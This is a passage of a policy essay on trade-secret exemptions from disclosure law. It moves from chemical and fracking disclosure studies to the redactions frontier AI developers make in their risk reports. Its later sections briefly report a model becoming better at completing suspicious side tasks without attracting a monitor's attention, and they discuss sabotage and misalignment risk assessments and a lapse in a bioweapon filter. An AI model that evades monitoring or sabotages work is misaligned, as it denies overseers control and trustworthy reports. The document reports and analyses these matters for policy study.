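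In November 2016 the EU's Court of Justice decided two cases about what counts as an emission. A Dutch bee foundation wanted data about imidacloprid, an insecticide made by Bayer, and Greenpeace and another group wanted the EU's file on the weedkiller glyphosate. The companies' side argued that the disclosure rule was meant for factory chimneys, but the court held that a farmer who sprays a field also releases emissions. The public could therefore see information about releases that were real or foreseeable in normal use, but not about remote or hypothetical ones. It could also see information about the effects of those releases and about whether regulators had assessed them correctly.

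Later rulings on glyphosate came close to separating hazard information from know-how. In 2018 a lower EU court let the European Commission withhold details of the substance's impurities and composition, because they concerned the ingredient as manufactured rather than the product farmers sprayed. In 2019 the same court ordered the EU's food safety agency to release studies of whether glyphosate was toxic or caused cancer. (Americans who want a pesticide study must first sign a declaration about multinational companies, which Davis says makes it impossible to publish the study anywhere.)

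Baskut Tuncak, then the UN Special Rapporteur on hazardous substances and wastes, took the strictest position. In a 2015 report to the Human Rights Council, he argued that health and safety information about toxic substances should not be confidential. Governments had accepted a similar principle in a 2006 declaration on chemicals. A rapporteur's recommendations are not binding, so it is up to governments to put the principle into law.

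| Rule | What a firm cannot keep secret | What it can keep secret | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA | Health and safety studies | Manufacturing processes, proportions of mixtures and some chemical names | The EPA |
| Hazard Communication Standard | Dangers and precautions, and the chemical's name in a medical emergency | The name in other cases, except from people with a proven need | The manufacturer, unless OSHA or a court overrules it |
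| Community Right-to-Know Act | Amounts released and their health effects | The chemical's name | The EPA, after a written justification |
| EU law under the Aarhus Convention | Information on real or foreseeable emissions | Other commercial information, unless the public interest in it is greater | The authority that holds the information, then the courts |
| UN Special Rapporteur's proposal | Health and safety information on toxic substances | Other business information | Governments |

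Under all of these rules, firms have the best claim to secrecy about how they make things. The main disagreement is about the names of chemicals.

### Did the Toxics Release Inventory reduce pollution?

Companies' reported releases fell quickly. The EPA calculates that manufacturers' releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by about 45 per cent between 1988 and 1999. Releases from all the facilities the inventory covers fell by 21 per cent between 2013 and 2022.

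A professor at Louisiana State University used the figures to calculate that plants in Louisiana released nearly ten times as much pollution per worker as plants in New Jersey and California. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA first released the data. PBS cites a later study that found the companies whose shares fell most then reduced their emissions significantly. It also quotes a Dow Chemical executive who thought that compulsory disclosure had produced more voluntary reductions than all other legislation combined.

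The fall of 45 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies report their own releases and are allowed to estimate them without installing monitors. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors, and found that large reported reductions did not always come with similar reductions in the air. They also checked the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of real measurements, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9, and people who guess or invent figures tend not to reproduce this pattern. The companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow the expected pattern.

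Even the genuine reductions may have had other causes. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, for example, and some factories closed or moved abroad. Nobody had collected comparable figures before the inventory began, so researchers can't tell whether releases were already falling. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, describe the evidence on the inventory as mixed and any changes as hard to attribute to disclosure. Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer found that house prices in Massachusetts hardly responded to the inventory, so many neighbours may not have been reading it.

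The inventory is therefore good evidence that disclosure can embarrass companies, but weaker evidence that it reduces air pollution. It gives little support to the fear that disclosure destroys trade secrets, because a competitor can't do much with knowing how much benzene a plant emitted.

### Cleaner water and fewer experiments

Fracking offers a better test because states began requiring companies to disclose information about their wells at different times between 2010 and 2015, and public agencies were already measuring the water in nearby streams. Companies had to report who had drilled each well, where and when, and which chemicals they had used. Most of these reports went to FracFocus, a public website. Every state let companies withhold the names of chemicals they claimed as trade secrets.

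Fracking a well brings up very salty water from deep underground, and some may reach streams if the company spills it. Bonetti and colleagues studied 325,351 measurements of four salts in 2,209 watersheds across sixteen states from 2006 to 2019. They compared watersheds with fracking to nearby ones without it, before and after each state's disclosure rule took effect. Salt concentrations in the fracking watersheds fell by 9 to 14 per cent relative to the others. The fall was clear for chloride, barium and strontium, but not for bromide.

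Several checks suggest that the fall in salt levels was not a coincidence. Levels did not fall significantly around conventional wells, which the rules did not cover, and pollutants unconnected with fracking, such as phosphorus, showed no consistent change. Salt usually spikes three to six months after drilling starts, when the wastewater comes up, and this spike was 22 per cent smaller once the rules were in force. Spills and other incidents also became less common in the four states with suitable records.

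Public pressure seems to be why the water improved. After the rules took effect, local newspapers published more about fracking and the environment, groups opposed to fracking gained volunteers, and protests became more common. The water improved more in places that already had a local newspaper or an environmental group. These findings fit the argument that people who share a risk need information to have a say in it. They are weaker evidence that the information helped individuals protect themselves. Earlier work had also found salt concentrations well below toxic levels, so the study does not show that anyone's health improved.

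The companies had warned that competitors would copy their fluids, and they were right. In *Learning by Viewing?*, Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021) studied 4,862 wells in Pennsylvania. From February 2011, companies there had to report their chemicals to the state, but competitors had to book weeks ahead to read the paper reports and could see only about 25 a day. In April 2012 the state switched to FracFocus, a public website. The researchers later obtained the old reports, so they knew what companies had been using before competitors could easily find out.

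The researchers scored each pair of wells from 0, if the fluids had no chemicals in common, to 1, if the fluids were identical. When a company could look up another's recipe, the similarity between their fluids rose by about 0.01 on average, which is very small. But copying a successful company could raise a well's output considerably. For a typical well drilled by one operator, Hunt, in the north-east of the state, the researchers' model predicts about 29 per cent more gas per foot if the fluid moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile of similarity to successful companies' published recipes. Similarity to recipes that nobody could look up made no measurable difference.

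Companies also experimented less. Fetter and colleagues counted a fluid as experimental if it did not belong to any group of similar recipes among the previous 1,000 wells. The share of wells using such fluids fell from 6.6 per cent before April 2012 to 3.8 per cent afterwards. The fall was especially large among the most productive companies, whose experiments others copied most.

That result is less certain than the one about water because it comes from comparing the same state before and after the change, and companies might have been settling on good recipes by 2012 anyway. Fewer experiments may mean fewer discoveries, but copying spreads the good ones faster. The researchers did not try to work out whether the public gained or lost overall.

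The same rules could have made companies both more careful with wastewater and less willing to try new fluids. The fall in experiments gives more direct support to the argument that secrecy rewards innovation than Png's figures on research spending do, because these companies actually had to publish something. The copying is also the kind of thing people have in mind when they complain of unjust enrichment, since one company paid for the trials and another got more gas. But it does not show that the gain was unjust or that anyone owned the recipe.

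The disclosure rules did little to limit companies' freedom to do business. Companies drilled slightly fewer new wells than before, and the rules had no significant effect on how much the wells produced. More than 90 per cent of the improvement in water quality came from cleaner operation rather than less drilling.

The safety gains and the weaker incentives may have come from different parts of the same report. Competitors needed the list of chemicals, but someone testing a stream may find it more useful to know who drilled upstream and when. The salt in the streams comes from deep rock whatever recipe a company uses, and Bonetti and colleagues found that the water improved about as much where companies had greatly changed the toxicity of their fluids as where they had changed it only slightly.

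This suggests that a state could publish the location, date and operator of each well, protect the details of the recipe, and keep much of the benefit with less harm to innovation. But neither study tested such a rule. The names of toxic chemicals may have drawn people to the protests, and a rule that left them out might have attracted much less attention.

### How many of the secrets were genuine?

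To protect genuine trade secrets, a state has to check which secrecy claims are valid, but McFeeley (2014) found that most states accepted claims about fracking chemicals without any justification or oversight. Federal law does not make up for this, because none of its provisions requires companies to disclose a fracking fluid's composition in detail, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydraulic Fracturing*.

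Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu of Harvard examined reports that companies filed with the FracFocus registry between 2013 and April 2015. Companies withheld 16.5 per cent of the chemicals, compared with 11 per cent in an EPA analysis covering 2011 to 2013, according to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*, though Konschnik had expected companies to become more comfortable with disclosure as more states adopted the registry. Because each report lists many chemicals, even a fairly low rate of withholding can leave most reports incomplete. According to *An Environmental FOIA*, 70 per cent or more of reports in 2015 had at least one confidential ingredient.

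Konschnik and Dayalu also found that companies withheld over 75 per cent less when they listed chemicals separately from products, without saying which product contained which chemical. FracFocus adopted a similar format in 2016, but Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi later found that rates of withholding remained high. Perhaps the companies that had voluntarily used separate lists were already more open.

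Underhill and colleagues (2024) calculated that the weight of fracking chemicals whose names companies withheld rose from 728 million pounds in 2014 to 2.96 billion pounds in 2022. But weight is a poor measure of secrecy because the total rises when companies use more fluid in each well, even if their disclosure habits do not change.

None of these figures proves that companies made false claims, since they might have had many real secrets. *Comply or Explain* (Jiang, 2024) used a better test, comparing sites run by the same operator. A recipe is worth about as much to competitors wherever a company uses it, so a company that only wants to protect its recipes has no obvious reason to withhold more at some sites than at others. Jiang found that companies with little innovation to protect withheld more chemicals where there was no monitoring nearby, apparently using trade secrecy to avoid scrutiny.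 None of the four moral arguments supports that, because there was probably no innovation to reward, no recipe to own or copy, and no rival to keep out.

Companies often drop weak confidentiality claims when asked to justify them. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the EPA challenged only about fourteen claims a year under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and that companies withdrew nearly all of them. The agency may have chosen the most doubtful claims to challenge, so we can't assume the rest were as weak.

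A 2017 Montana law requires the state's oil and gas board to see evidence for each trade secret claim about fracking chemicals. The Daily Climate's *Fix trade secret law to protect precious water from fracking* examined a sample of chemicals used by Halliburton, the world's largest fracking company. It concluded that some might not be legitimate trade secrets but that others were, including a line of products designed to do less damage to the environment. Checking each claim could let Montana's board protect products like these without protecting everything else.

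Stricter rules on secrecy have not clearly made water cleaner. Bonetti and colleagues compared states that set several conditions for a trade secret exemption with states that set few or none. Water quality improved more in the stricter states, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is less surprising if most of the pollution comes from spilled wastewater, because disclosing the chemical names that firms withheld would not have prevented the spills.

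The chemicals' names matter much more after an accident. In 2014 a fire at a well site in Clarington, Ohio, set off about thirty explosions, and thousands of gallons of chemicals ran into a creek. According to *An Environmental FOIA*, Halliburton gave firefighters a partial list of the chemicals a few days later, leaving out the ones it considered proprietary. Ten states let companies withhold such names even from medical staff treating patients who were exposed. This is hard to justify, because a doctor treating a patient is not going to compete with the company and can promise to keep the name confidential.

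### Should the definition of a trade secret include precaution?

Zink (2018), in *When Trade Secrecy Goes Too Far*, proposes a more general solution, which is to write the precautionary principle into the definition of a trade secret so that information that endangers public health would no longer qualify. The principle is, roughly, that we should guard against a serious danger without waiting for proof of harm. About twenty new chemicals reach the American market every week, and Zink argues that the public serves as test subjects while companies keep the results secret.

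The proposal has an advantage over rules that wait for certainty, because a company could not keep an alarming rat study secret on the grounds that nobody had yet shown the same effect in people. This matches Hansson's view of early signs of danger.

But Zink's change to the definition would not make a company publish anything. Where no law requires disclosure, the solvent company could still keep its test results in the cabinet, and the town would depend on somebody leaking them. The change would protect an engineer who did so from a suit for misappropriation. It would also help where a disclosure law exempts trade secrets, because the results would no longer qualify for the exemption.

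The change could also remove too much protection. The recipe for a dangerous chemical might count as information that endangers public health, and a rival could then bribe an engineer for it without violating trade secret law. That would not make the neighbours safer, and the rival might open a second factory to make the chemical. Firms that had relied on the old definition could also bring takings claims like Monsanto's.

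Courts would also have to tell harmful secrets from harmless ones, a problem Buccafusco and colleagues describe. Precaution gives judges a default when the evidence is uncertain, but it does not set a threshold for how much evidence of danger is enough. Nearly any new chemical might turn out to be harmful, so without a threshold Zink's exception could cover most of the industry.

The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, opposed the EPA's policy of naming chemicals in health studies. According to Steinzor, it argued that a chemical's identity could be a company's most valuable intellectual property, and that even the manufacturer's name could be a trade secret. It warned that disclosure might discourage innovation, including the development of greener chemicals, and drive jobs abroad.

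This argument has some force before a chemical goes on sale. A study that names both the company and the chemical may reveal the company's plans to competitors, perhaps years in advance, and they could start work on something similar. Once the product is on sale, competitors can buy and analyse it. Davis points out that mass spectrometers, which identify substances by the masses of their molecules, are very good at this. Most people who live near a factory don't have this equipment, so they need the company's name to find out whether the factory makes the chemical in the study.

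Steinzor complains that the Council gave no evidence for its predictions. The fall in fracking experiments is some evidence for the general worry, but the companies in Pennsylvania were publishing most of the contents of each mixture, which reveals much more than naming one chemical in a toxicity study.

Legislators could get most of what Zink wants by changing disclosure laws and leaving the definition of a trade secret alone. They could say that some information, such as emissions data and health studies, never qualifies for an exemption, as EU law already does for emissions. Companies could still sue people who stole their recipes. A company developing a chemical could keep its name off a study until it began selling the chemical, or until people outside the laboratory might come into contact with the chemical.

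For other environmental information, *An Environmental FOIA* recommends a rule based on British practice. Government agencies would release what they held unless the company showed that its interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing. Precaution would matter most while a claim awaited review. Under TSCA, unreviewed claims kept information secret for decades, so companies benefited from the EPA's shortage of staff. If unreviewed claims lapsed instead, companies would have a reason to make fewer claims and support the good ones with evidence. Publication can't be undone, so the agency should give a company time to object first, but this need not take more than a few weeks.

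## Do the justifications cover what frontier AI developers withhold?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, work under much newer disclosure rules than chemical companies do. Several of them warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe, but withhold much of the evidence that would help outsiders judge how likely that is. They give commercial reasons, like the solvent company's, and also say that publishing some of the evidence would be dangerous.

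### What developers promised and what the law lets them redact

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to be open about how they managed severe risks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company that keeps this promise can't withhold information just because it is a trade secret. It has to compare what it would lose by disclosing the information with what society would gain. But the company makes that comparison itself, and nobody can sue it for judging wrongly.

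California's SB 53, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), legally requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They may redact what they must to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

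SB 53 is more lenient on trade secrets than the promise the companies made in Seoul, because it doesn't require weighing the public's need against the company's loss. A developer may redact a genuine trade secret of modest value even if the public badly needs to know it. But SB 53 is stricter in that it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

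New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also lets developers redact trade secrets. As Hattingh describes the 2025 bill, it required developers to justify their redactions as far as they could, and it let the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security ask for the full text. The bill did not require them to ask or specify what they could do if they disagreed with a redaction. Legislators have since made the act more like California's.

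Developers also withhold a great deal by leaving it out of their documents rather than redacting it. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. xAI argued in its lawsuit against California that a competitor who knew its training data sources could imitate its models. That commercial reason for secrecy applies less well to information about a model's effects on people, which might show a competitor which customers to pursue but not how to build the model.

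### Five redactions in March

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. One covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions the model might take on its own that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text of that report in March 2026, including five passages it had removed from the public version.

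METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examines what Anthropic redacted, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic labelled four of the redactions "intellectual property protection". METR accepted those labels, although it found that one passage was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth redaction "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security.

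They concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on their conclusions. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible".

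This is a good example of a company keeping its secrets while telling the public what it needs to know. But the number of redactions doesn't measure how much a company has withheld. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of the reviewers' questions privately, and the reviewers did not assess whether it should have published those answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February risk report, had no specific redactions to assess, but the risk report relied substantially on internal tests and surveys that the public could read only in summary.

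### The speed of research at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

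Part of the evidence was an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and called that judgment substantially uncertain.

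According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR's investigators had found most informative, though it let them publish their main conclusions. The withheld material included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that this confidential information could accelerate other AI developers.

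In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and had removed nothing. Increased secrecy is therefore too simple an explanation for the difference between March and November. The subject explains much of it. A company can discuss whether its model is likely to sabotage anything without explaining how it trains models, but evidence about the speed of its research comes largely from records of that training.

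### Less than two, or about two?

Anthropic had already described this acceleration in its August risk report, and METR was able to compare the public report with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

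The difference matters because a factor of two is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches it when progress runs, or Anthropic expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

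Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was consistent with its estimate of 1.97, and its researchers had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But readers of the public version couldn't tell that the estimate was so close to two, or that the company thought it might be too low. None of the four justifications for trade secrets supports leaving this out. A competitor can't build anything from knowing that the estimate was "about two" instead of "less than two", so Anthropic could have published the more informative wording and kept every measurement secret.

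### Four things a developer might withhold

Whether the justifications apply depends on who could use the information, and for what.

| What the developer withholds | A competitor could use it to | An attacker could use it to | The public could use it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training method | Build a better or cheaper model | Do little without enormous computing power | Do little, unless the method makes models more dangerous |
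| A dangerous-capability result | Learn that the capability is achievable | Choose which model to misuse | Demand safeguards |
| A known safeguard failure | Avoid the same mistake | Get past the safeguard until the developer fixes it | Judge whether to trust the developer's other safeguards |
| The pace of AI-driven research | Learn what works, if the evidence is detailed | Do very little | Press for new laws in time |

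A training method is production know-how, and all four justifications support keeping it secret. Suppose a developer discovers how to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, saving $500 million on a $1 billion training run. A competitor who read the method could save the same amount without paying for the failed experiments behind it. The developer would have the same complaint as Harshaw, whose employees left with its crystal-growing method. Pennsylvania's fracking companies showed how readily competitors use what they can read.

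A developer can often disclose facts about a method's dangers without disclosing the method. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic scanned the model's training tasks for any that rewarded it for seeking power. Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks, and that people had checked those tasks and found that they looked no more worrying than the rest. METR published both facts without revealing any of the tasks.

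A dangerous-capability result is a finding that a model can do something harmful, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The result has some value to a competitor, but much less than a training method does. Hattingh points out that the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could itself be a trade secret, since competitors who learned of it would know that it was possible. This is a fair reason to keep quiet about an experiment that may come to nothing, but a weak one once the developer is using or selling the model, because the capability is then a danger to other people.

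The other justifications don't help the developer much more. Ownership has never included a right to use property to injure people, and a member of the public who learns that a model is dangerous isn't competing with its developer. But a developer that must publish bad results has a reason to avoid testing, as with the solvent company's reactor. California partly deals with this by requiring large developers to describe how they assess their models for catastrophic risk and to publish summaries of the results.

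Publishing only part of a result can make a risk look larger or smaller than it is. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had flaws and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the capability, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected flaws.

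The justifications are weakest for a known safeguard failure. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, and for the next eleven months the filters did not cover contractors' conversations. The company disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report.

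Keeping this gap secret would have protected no innovation, since there was nothing for a competitor to copy. A competitor that read about the gap might have checked its own filters, which would have made everyone safer. Anthropic risked only embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers, and under Justice Blackmun's footnote in *Monsanto*, that kind of harm doesn't count as the taking of a trade secret. There was a good safety reason for secrecy until Anthropic closed the gap, because a malicious contractor could have exploited it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, praised the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that it hadn't left out the worst of them.

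### Is the pace of research a trade secret?

The pace of AI-driven research is harder to classify. People need to know about it because AI that speeds up research may produce better AI, which speeds up research further. If that continues, governments will have less time to respond to each new danger than they expect.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, shows how much an overall doubling may imply. Progress in AI comes from using more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If computing power grows no faster than before, then methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double:

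½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Under other reasonable assumptions, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. Because easy discoveries run out faster when research speeds up, she guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve.

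These figures are rough, and Brinsa warns against confusing the two rates, since a researcher who sets up an experiment ten times faster may still have to wait for a training run. But if Cotra is even roughly right, "twice as fast" understates how much of the work AI is doing. Her readers can't check METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause, because Anthropic redacted them.

The commercial case for some of these redactions is strong. A table showing which bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome, and how much each new method had helped, would show competitors where to spend their money. It would be production know-how even if it had been written for another purpose. Forecasts of future models are business plans, which the freedom to compete covers. The overall rate is different, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

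The harder cases are measurements that would help both competitors and the public. People need these measurements less for self-protection than the townspeople need an evacuation map, because a household can do almost nothing about the speed of research at Anthropic. A much stronger argument for disclosure is that people should have a say in the risks they share. Legislators deciding whether to regulate AI research need to know whether the acceleration is real, how certain it is and whether it is likely to continue. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that the redactions left the public relying on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

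Midway through the investigation, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This omission is especially hard to explain by competition, because a competitor might learn something about Anthropic's priorities from the split, but not how to train a model. Outsiders would learn a good deal about how seriously the company took the danger.

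### When secrecy is meant to protect the public

Anthropic's main reason for the November redactions does not fit any of the four justifications, which all concern either a company's freedom or what it is owed for its work. A company that withholds information to prevent misuse, or to keep competitors from racing ahead, appeals to the interests of other people, often the same people who want the information.

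The argument about misuse is familiar from chemical plants. Congress restricted access to the worst-case studies of gas releases because terrorists might use them, and a developer has similar reasons not to publish a working method for getting past its filters. The argument about competition between developers is newer:

- Faster progress in AI leaves people less time to make it safe.
- The withheld evidence would help other developers go faster.
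- Publishing it would therefore put the public in more danger.
- The developer should therefore withhold it, even from people with a good claim to see it.

The first premise is plausible, but it applies to Anthropic's own speed as much as to anyone else's. Keeping the evidence secret does not slow Anthropic down. The company could reply that it is more careful than its competitors, and that a lead gives it room to slow down when it needs to. That may be true, but any developer could say the same, and outsiders need evidence to decide whom to believe.

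Outsiders can't easily check the second premise because they would need to read the withheld evidence. METR read it and, as Brinsa notes, reported Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it.

The conclusion also goes too far, because the premises support keeping the evidence from other developers but not from everybody. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter of 4 December 2026 to the chair of a House of Commons committee, White (2026) refused to supply the unredacted report. White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, said the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

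The chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case against publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still give it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so the fear of accelerating competitors is a reason to refuse his second request only if the committee might leak the material.

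White's letter also mentions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for laws that include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI helps build better AI. To set that limit, legislators would need to measure how fast the process is moving. Some of the evidence Anthropic redacted to avoid speeding up the race could therefore help governments slow it, a benefit missing from the argument for secrecy.

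### Telling the two kinds of reason apart

The information that would help competitors go faster is usually also what gives a developer its lead, so withholding it can protect both the public and the developer's profits. The safety reason may still be sincere and correct. But a developer will more easily believe a safety reason that is also profitable, so outsiders should ask for better evidence.

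A company's behavior is more informative when safety and competition give it reasons to act differently. If it withholds a method because the method is dangerous, it should also refuse to sell it to a business partner, and it should publish the method once the danger has passed, even if it is still worth money. A company worried only about competitors should be willing to show the evidence to people who can't compete with it.

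The company is also a poor final judge of whether safety justifies withholding information. A solvent company may waive or defend its commercial interests as it likes, because they belong to it. But if it says it is keeping residents uninformed for their own protection, they or their representatives should have some say in whether they want that protection. Congress made the decision about the worst-case studies, and it let people read the ones for plants near their homes. Anthropic alone made the decision about the METR report.

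A practical argument for tolerating redactions is that a developer that expected to lose control of its secrets might not let outsiders in at all. Anthropic had let METR see far more than any law required. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the report could not have been released otherwise. This argument justifies thanking Anthropic for cooperating, but it doesn't justify leaving disclosure to the company's goodwill. Mowshowitz also endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

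### A published warning and a withheld method

On 5 December 2026, the day after White's letter, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

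The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the two companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to resist quantum computers, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before.

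This is a much better case for secrecy than the redactions in METR's report. Criminals and spies could use a working method of attack immediately, while a bank can replace its cryptography without knowing how the attack works. The public learned that a danger exists and what to do about it. The companies also gave the findings to a government, so people outside the companies could also judge them.

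Commercial interest explains less of the secrecy here. Neither company sells attacks on cryptography, and both might have gained scientific credit by publishing the mathematics. The announcement advertised what their unreleased models can do, which would explain why they publicised the discovery but not why they hid the method.

The companies didn't create the weaknesses either. In that respect they are like the geologist who notices that a hillside may collapse and has a reason to warn people, but less of a duty than someone who caused the danger. However, the companies are building models that can find such weaknesses, and they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. As more developers build such models, more people will be able to find the same flaws, so the companies can't treat the danger as something they merely happened to notice.

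Withholding the algorithms' names is harder to justify than withholding the method, because an organisation with a thousand systems would like to know which to replace first. But publishing the names would also help attackers choose targets, and since the safe replacements are already public, the organisation can begin without knowing the names. Bitcoin owners are in a worse position. The Rupture Brief notes that the signatures that authorise bitcoin payments depend on one kind of mathematics, and that the companies did not reveal whether it was affected. Owners can't change the signature system on their own, so the general advice to switch is of little use to them.

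The secrecy also left people unsure how worried to be. The National Security Agency, which protects US government communications, had called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" three days earlier. In a separate statement that day, the agency and two other federal bodies described no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements may be accurate, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. But readers who can't see any of the evidence can't tell how much time remains.

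The reason for withholding the method will weaken as organisations replace the affected systems. The companies should then publish it, so that other cryptographers can check the claims and look for related flaws. A safety redaction should generally come with a date, or a condition such as a completed repair, after which the developer must publish the information or justify the secrecy again.

### Would a public-interest exception help?

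Hattingh proposes an exception that puts the public's need to understand catastrophic risks ahead of trade secrecy. It would restore roughly the balance in the Seoul commitments and make it binding. It would also deal with cases where hazard information and know-how are hard to separate. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents an efficient new safety test, which competitors could reconstruct from its basic idea. Under SB 53, the developer could redact the whole procedure, leaving outsiders unable to judge the test's quality. The exception would require the developer to reveal enough for them to judge it, even if a competitor learned something.

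Hattingh would also have developers send their redactions and reasons to the state attorney general, who could dispute a claim after hearing the developer's side and considering other ways to disclose the information. He thinks this is needed because the definition of a trade secret is so broad that developers will often have at least an argument for removing something. The history of unreviewed trade secret claims about chemicals supports him. A legislature would have to give the attorney general enough technical staff, or developers would again benefit from a backlog.

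The burden on developers seems reasonable. They would not have to publish their training methods, because the public can usually be reasonably informed without them. Hattingh also suggests that a statute could list items such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as always exempt. Disclosure under the exception would sometimes be expensive for a developer, but the law would require it only where the developer had no cheaper way to inform the public.

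The exception would probably not have changed the November redactions, though. SB 53's redaction rules cover documents that a developer publishes to comply with that part of the law, and METR's report was not one of them. Even if the rules had covered it, Hattingh's exception would still let developers redact for public safety. Anthropic could have argued that accelerating other developers would endanger the public, and redacted the same passages for that reason.

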